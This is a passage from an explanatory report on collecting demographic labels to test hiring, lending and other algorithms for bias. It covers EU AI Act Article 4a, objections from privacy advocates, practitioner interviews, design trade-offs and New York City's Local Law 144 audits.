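It is less clear whether the permission covers a tool already in use. He and colleagues, who wrote before the final text was adopted, read both the original exception and the Commission's proposal as limited to training, validation and testing data, which would exclude the results of a system in operation. The adopted rule for providers of high-risk systems still refers to the duties in Article 10(2), which concern those datasets. The rule for deployers instead refers to biases in general, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, so it seems to cover an employer's shortlists.

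If that reading is right, the Act gives the software company no clear permission to use ethnicity data when it monitors its tool for discriminatory results after launch, even though the Act requires that monitoring. The employer has permission, but Article 4a doesn't require the employer to use it. The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that the final version could come by the end of the year.

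### Deletion, and monitoring over several years

The employer must delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias. It can reasonably keep the data until it has run the same 4,000 applicants through the corrected tool to check whether the correction worked. An employer that finds no bias has nothing to correct, so only the retention period limits how long it can keep the data. Article 4a does not set the length of that period, but the GDPR requires it to be no longer than the purpose needs.

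Bias can return when the applicants change or the software company updates its tool, so a single test is not enough. Each new test requires answers from new applicants and a new justification for asking them. The employer can still keep totals, such as 124 shortlisted out of 400, if the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

Totals are enough to follow a simple rate over time, and adding them up across years helps with small groups. If 40 applicants a year belong to a group and the tool shortlists 12 of them, the margin of error on that 30% is 14 points. Five years at that rate give 60 out of 200 and a margin of 6 points. But the employer can't use totals to answer a question that nobody thought of before the deletion. If the software company releases a new version in the third year, the employer can't try it on earlier applicants and compare the results by ethnicity. It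 also can't check whether the gap was concentrated among older women, unless it counted them separately at the time.

The design by He and colleagues splits each label in half between an employer and an independent body. It avoids some of these limits because it relies on consent instead of the AI Act's exception. The independent body asks applicants only after they know the outcome of their application. It also creates a dummy value for everyone who declines, so the employer cannot tell who answered. Article 4a's deletion rule would not apply to these labels, but the GDPR's storage limits would. The remaining weakness is that the answers come from volunteers.

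The researchers tested the calculations on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024 on InfoJobs, a large European employment platform. The whole process took about 46 minutes, which showed that the computation is practical at that scale. But the test used only age and gender, which candidates had already volunteered, and InfoJobs itself acted as the independent body. The test therefore left open whether applicants would trust an outside body with their ethnicity, and who that body should be. InfoJobs avoided special category data partly because of the extra legal work, which suggests that even a company keen to measure fairness may stop at the attributes it can use easily.

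### The objections from digital rights groups

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026) opposes the whole amending regulation, including Article 4a. EDRi is a network of digital rights organisations, and eight other groups signed the paper, including Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. They call the new exception "worrying" and fear it will make sensitive data a normal part of building and running AI systems.

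They doubt that pseudonymisation protects people, because a detailed record can identify someone without a name, and they cite recent research in which AI tools easily re-identified people from such records. The criticism is fair, since an applicant's ethnicity, age, town and last three employers would often point to one person. But pseudonymisation is only one of the safeguards in Article 4a, and the others limit who can see the data and how long it is kept.

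The groups' point about oversight is harder to answer. Systems outside the high-risk class are exempt from most of the Act's requirements, so regulators will find it harder to notice if a company misuses the sensitive data it collects to test them. The EDPB and EDPS say that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising this processing. But Article 4a requires an organisation to keep records, not to tell an authority that it has started processing the data, so an authority may learn of a problem only after a complaint or an inspection.

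In criticizing Article 4a, EDRi does not propose another way to find ethnic bias in a system that has no ethnicity data. The authorities accepted that failing to look for bias can also do harm. For recruitment, their position seems stronger, because applicants can't see how a tool treats other people and so can rarely detect discrimination themselves. The case for collecting sensitive data is much weaker for a system with little effect on anyone's life, and will depend on how narrowly regulators interpret "strictly necessary".

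The groups also warn about a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, which the Commission published on the same day as the AI proposal and which is still being negotiated. They say it would create further exceptions for sensitive data in AI development, including where removing the data from a dataset is impossible or disproportionately difficult. Such an exception would let developers keep sensitive data they never intended to use to check for bias. In *EU AI Act*, a guide last updated on 28 October, Fazlioglu (2026) expects the two proposals to further change how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together.

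## The proposal to record labels from the start, and the objections to it

EU law now permits organisations to process sensitive data to look for bias, but it does not make them ask anyone for it. Proactive label collection would go further. An organisation would ask for labels before it suspected any particular disparity, and store them so that it could measure one later. The argument for this has five premises, which come from different writers:

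1. An organisation cannot see a disparity between groups unless it knows who belongs to them. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019), in *Awareness in Practice*, start from this claim.
2. Nobody can reliably label past decisions afterwards. Bogen and colleagues cite the refunds to Ally's car-loan customers as evidence.
3. Guessed labels are trustworthy only if someone has checked them against true ones. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, describes companies and agencies that make such checks.
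4. Small groups, and combinations such as race and disability, need many records. The practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed had run into this problem.
5. If an organisation asks only after a complaint, the people who answer will be unrepresentative. Andrus and colleagues come closest to supporting this, because they report that some companies began collecting labels only under public pressure.

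Some of these premises call for everyone's label, while others call only for a sample.

### Everyone's label, or a sample

A sample is enough to measure most disparities. Bogen and colleagues quote a 2003 analysis of US health care, which concluded that having data on race does not guarantee action, but that its absence "essentially guarantees that none of those actions will occur". That is a little too strong, because people can notice a problem without labels. Bogen's 2024 guide for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, gives several examples. Researchers who observed predictive policing in Delhi found that crimes in slums were over-reported, and journalists have tested voice assistants with different accents. Such methods rarely measure the size of a gap between legally protected groups. In the Dutch student-grant case, a survey of lawyers led people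 to suspect a disparity, but only official totals showed how large it was.

Whether old decisions can be labelled by group later depends on who else holds the information. The Dutch statistics office counted the 2014 students by origin ten years later. In 2007 the US Federal Reserve studied credit scores by combining credit records with race data from the Social Security Administration, but the work took considerable government time and resources. Private companies usually cannot do this. After the Ally settlement, the CFPB used BISG estimates of race to decide which borrowers were likely to be owed money, and some White borrowers received cheques.

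Having everyone's label matters most for compensation. A sample can show that a lender overcharged its Black customers, but it can't identify the customers outside the sample who should get money back. If guesses of customers' race were as accurate as those for the North Carolina voters, about 26 of every 100 refunds meant for Black customers would go to other people, and about 35 of every 100 Black customers would get nothing. The lender could ask customers to state their race when they claim, but the money would give some people a reason to lie. It could also repay everyone affected by the policy, as DUO did.

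Checking guesses requires far fewer labels than recording everyone's group. According to Bogen, Meta paid a panel of users to state their race so it could test BISG on its own data. In the voter-record experiments, true labels for 1% of people were enough to check the signs of two covariances. But the labelled people must resemble the population under study.

Small and overlapping groups are the best reason to label everyone, but even labelling everyone may not provide enough data on each group. Andrus and colleagues give the example of five attributes with four options each, which make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. An estimate within five percentage points takes about 384 labels per group, so an organisation would need 393,216 labels even if every combination were equally common. Most organisations would have to choose a few combinations to study, and some of the practitioners had used written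 customer feedback to choose them.

An organisation that labels only the group it expects to do worst could miss the group that ends up worst off. Tomar looked at cases in which adjustment to equalized odds narrowed a race or sex gap but made results worse when race and sex were combined. In 73.4% of them, the combination with the lowest accuracy changed after the adjustment. Much of this was chance, since the figure was 58.4% for ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, but a change due to chance could still leave the worst-off group unlabelled.

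The evidence that late requests produce skewed samples is indirect. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a common cycle in which an organisation launches a system, individual reports expose discrimination, and the organisation hastily redesigns the system. They don't measure who would answer a survey sent after those reports. There are still good reasons to expect a bias, because people who feel badly treated may be keener to answer, or may already have left. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers from one group and fails 400 of them. If half of those 400 and a tenth of the other 600 leave before the company surveys them, 740 remain, and the failure rate among them is 27% instead of 40%.

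Asking a random sample of people when they sign up would avoid this, though some would still refuse. The design tested at InfoJobs instead asks applicants only after they know the result. That should reassure people who fear that their answer will count against them, but the result can then influence who answers.

The argument is therefore stronger for an early random sample, with follow-up of people who don't reply, than for labelling everyone. The argument also assumes that measurement leads to better results, which is hard to prove. Mortgage lending to minority and lower-income communities rose significantly in the 1992 data, soon after US lenders had to start recording race. Racial gaps in health care have narrowed since a 2003 report prompted insurers and hospitals to collect more data. Bogen and colleagues say they can't tell from their case studies whether collecting data caused any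 of these improvements.

### Why organisations do not collect labels

US law on recording race is inconsistent, with different rules for mortgages and car loans. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the lending rules at the time, proposed in 1995 and again in 1998 to let lenders outside the mortgage market ask about race if they chose to. Supporters pointed out that recording race had not led to the predicted discrimination in mortgage lending. Lenders objected to the cost and warned that the question could deter minority applicants. In 2003 the Federal Reserve kept the ban, partly because it still feared discrimination and partly because voluntary collection would give incomplete and inconsistent data. The second reason is not an objection to requiring all lenders to ask.

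In employment, by contrast, nearly 70,000 employers a year were giving regulators totals by race and sex as of 2017, covering more than 50 million employees, according to Bogen and colleagues. They found little criticism of the practice, perhaps because the law justified it clearly. In health care, many insurers at first believed that asking about race was illegal. Lawyers concluded that it was allowed, and insurers began to collect the data voluntarily, although many patients did not answer.

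Technology companies had little guidance, and Andrus and colleagues' interviews with 38 practitioners show the effects. Privacy law was an obstacle even for people who worked in the US, because their companies followed the EU's rules or the principle of collecting no more data than they need. Race was the most obvious gap. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said one product manager. Companies often tested for gender bias simply because they had data on gender.

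Several obstacles had to do with the company's own interests:

- Lawyers feared that a company which found discrimination, and had no plan to fix it, would be easier to sue.
- Managers wanted evidence that work on fairness would improve the company's main business targets.
- Staff expected bad publicity if a company with a poor record on privacy started asking about race.
- Few people answered voluntary surveys. One financial firm got so few replies that it used them only to check data from other sources.
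- Practitioners who did find a gap often didn't know how to correct it, or whether the company would let them.

The fear of lawsuits is a particular problem for any voluntary scheme, because organizations can choose the safer option of not checking for discrimination. US lending rules reduce that fear by keeping a lender's self-test results from government agencies in most cases. A lender that finds a likely violation must still try to establish its cause and extent.

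Andrus and colleagues recruited their 38 interviewees through their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn, and 34 of them worked for commercial technology companies. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the obstacles are, but not of how common each one is. Andrus and colleagues also argue against simply removing the obstacles, because some reflect real risks to the people who provide the data.

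### Theft, misuse and government access

A list of people's religion, race or sexual orientation can do great harm if the wrong person gets it. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that government agencies increasingly ask companies for the data they hold, and that in the worst cases a label could get someone detained or deported. US immigration authorities have bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

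People can also put data to new uses without intending harm. The US government developed PATTERN, a risk score based on demographic data and criminal records, to guide rehabilitation programmes for prisoners. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, federal prisons received instructions to use it when deciding whom to move to home confinement. Some practitioners in the 2021 interviews were not confident that their companies would use labels collected for fairness tests only for those tests.

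Encryption and strict access rules make theft and casual misuse of the labels less likely, but no company can rule out a future government demanding them. A company with surnames and addresses can already guess people's race without asking, though a stored answer is more reliable than a guess. Deleting the labels early would help, but the proposal depends on keeping them for questions that nobody has thought of yet.

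Recording labels for only a sample of customers exposes fewer people. If a company with 150,000 customers asks 1% of them, a thief can steal at most 1,500 labels. The other customers still face some risk, because the company could train a model on those answers to guess everyone else's group. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the term "privacy dependencies" for this problem, in which one person's privacy depends on what similar people disclose.

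### Categories that misdescribe people

A form that offers two sexes and six races will describe some people wrongly. Even a well-designed question about race captures only one aspect of it. The race a person identifies with, the race they report on a form, the race strangers see and the race the person thinks strangers see can all differ. Self-reported race can therefore miss discrimination based on appearance, which Airbnb set out to measure.

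The usual remedy is to let people choose several options or write their own. LinkedIn allows this on its survey, but may then sort the answers into broader groups, so that "Korean" becomes "East Asian". Some sorting is needed to make the groups large enough to compare. One health-care practitioner worried that the data can't help a patient whose answer is so rare that no one else shares it.

This objection applies even more to guesses, since BISG can produce only the census categories, while a survey can offer others. That is a reason to ask people rather than guess. But labels recorded from the start can become outdated, because people's identities change. An answer about gender from 2026 may be wrong by the time someone analyses it in 2036. Andrus and Villeneuve say that people should at least be able to update their answers.

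Analysts may also treat group membership as the cause of a disparity. If a model predicts more arrests among Black people, part of the explanation may be where the police patrol. An analyst who has labels but no data on policing could mistake the effects of discrimination for a characteristic of the group.

### Attributes people may not want to disclose

Sexual orientation and many disabilities are invisible, and disclosing them can bring stigma or physical danger. Bogen strongly advises against guessing them, since a guess may reveal a secret if it is right and can do damage even if it is wrong. One finance practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that regulators don't enforce the ban on discrimination by sexuality, because they know the data are hard to obtain.

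Trust seems to affect people's willingness to share data. Microsoft's research found that people with disabilities were open to sharing data if it would help disabled people, and were most comfortable when disability organisations were directly involved. The definition of disability also matters, because legal definitions can be much narrower than people's own.

Some useful tests need no personal labels. A company can check whether people who use its accessibility features encounter more errors, without assuming that each of them is disabled. Researchers have also tested language models with 56 phrases that describe people with disabilities, to see whether mentioning disability changed how the models classified a text. Neither test would measure how disabled applicants fare in hiring. But given the danger of disclosure, anonymous surveys and tests like these seem a better starting point than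 a permanent record attached to a name.

### Measurement in place of action

An organisation may measure its disparities for years without acting on them. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* argues that measurement can also distract from a bigger problem. Its example is the risk scores that US courts use to decide whether to hold someone in jail before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, but courts using unbiased scores would still jail people on the basis of statistics about others. More labels would help researchers measure bias in the scores but would not address this problem.

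Andrus and Villeneuve add that a company that holds the data also chooses the definition of fairness. It could pick a measure on which it already does well, or make small adjustments and then declare the system fair.

Labels can also lead to practical improvements. At one hospital described in the 2021 interviews, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of information about the infection in Spanish. They did not have to change the model, but they would not have noticed the pattern if the hospital had not recorded patients' languages. Andrus and colleagues recommend that organisations decide on their goals, and give staff the power to act, before collecting any data. This answers the objection only if someone outside the organisation can check that it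 does what it promised.

### More demands on people already under scrutiny

Poor and minority communities already provide more data to the police, welfare offices and other authorities than most people do. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that fairness could become another excuse to watch them. People may also change their behaviour in response. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

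Collecting as many labels from a small group as from everybody else places a greater burden on the small group's members. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a company's 150,000 customers, and the company wants 384 labels from its members and 384 from the other customers. It needs answers from about one in eight members of the small group, but only about one in 383 of the others. Payment doesn't necessarily make this fair. When a data company offered Māori speakers $45 an hour to record their language, advocates for Māori control of data objected that they would rather build their own tools.

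But refusing to collect labels can hurt the same communities. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their records, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were. Whether the burden of answering is worthwhile depends on who benefits from the answers, and the people asked have a good claim to help decide whether it is.

### Comparing ways to collect labels

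Bogen previously worked at Meta on some of the projects that the 2024 guide describes. The guide treats ways of obtaining labels separately from ways of protecting them, so an organisation can combine several of the designs below.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary answers, with a stated purpose | People describe themselves and know why | Few may answer, and some groups less than others |
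| Separate storage | Most staff can't see or use the labels | The organisation can change its own rules |
| Trusted third party | The organisation never holds individual labels | Someone must choose, pay and supervise the third party |
| Sample survey | Most people disclose nothing | Small groups are hard to measure |
| Community control | The people described set the terms | Organisations may refuse to take part |

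Storing labels separately can delay the discovery of disparities. Banks often let only a compliance team see the labels, which stops the people who build a model from misusing them. But those people then learn of a disparity only when the model is nearly finished and they have fewer ways to fix it. LinkedIn's encrypted system partly solves this problem by giving product teams the group results without the labels. A small organisation may also not have enough specialists for two teams.

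Time limits involve a similar trade-off. Airbnb and Meta decided to keep individual records for 30 days. Regular retests would then require new answers each time, as they would under the EU's deletion rule. Bogen notes that this could cancel out the benefit of deletion. A new random sample each year would spread those requests over different people.

Third parties may get more answers when they ask for demographic data. In UK government research, 65% of respondents said they would be comfortable giving a third party this data for fairness tests. They trusted consumer rights organisations most and technology companies least. Under one proposal, an insurer would send its customers to a consumer group, which would both ask for their race and test the insurer's pricing model. A national statistics office can also act as the third party without collecting new data, as in the Netherlands, but only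 for attributes it already records.

Community control comes in two main forms. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the data for them. Some Indigenous tribes that run their own data collection have rejected "blood quantum", a rule imposed from outside that defines membership by ancestry. Andrus and Villeneuve consider community control the most promising approach because it also gives people a say in what counts as fair. They concede that companies are unlikely to deal with such bodies unless the law pushes them to.

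Regulators are taking more interest in fairness tests. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a 2026 event, says that the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission has raised concerns with LinkedIn about how job adverts are targeted. The concern is that employers can choose an audience by education or current employer, which may steer women towards care work and men towards better-paid technical jobs.

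### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to report results by group if they use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The main duties listed in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* are to commission an independent audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The list does not include asking candidates for their race or sex. Many employers don't keep this information, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports, so they lack the data to calculate the results the law requires.

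The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 37% of the group with the highest rate and 31% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.84. The audit covers only race and sex, including combinations such as Black women. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

That exclusion makes sense for a small employer but not for a large one. If 1,000 people apply, 2% is 20 people, too few for a reliable rate. If 100,000 apply, the auditor can exclude a group of 1,900, even though a selection rate of 30% for that group would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A minimum number of people, such as the 25 that Tomar used, would avoid this problem, though 25 is too few for a precise estimate.

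Few audits have appeared. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had one. Employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and some say their tools don't qualify, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers stopped using such tools. Dropping the tools may protect applicants from bias in them, or it may return the decision to managers whose choices nobody has to audit.

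DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city's consumer department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but it struggled to spot violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants to such employers often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.
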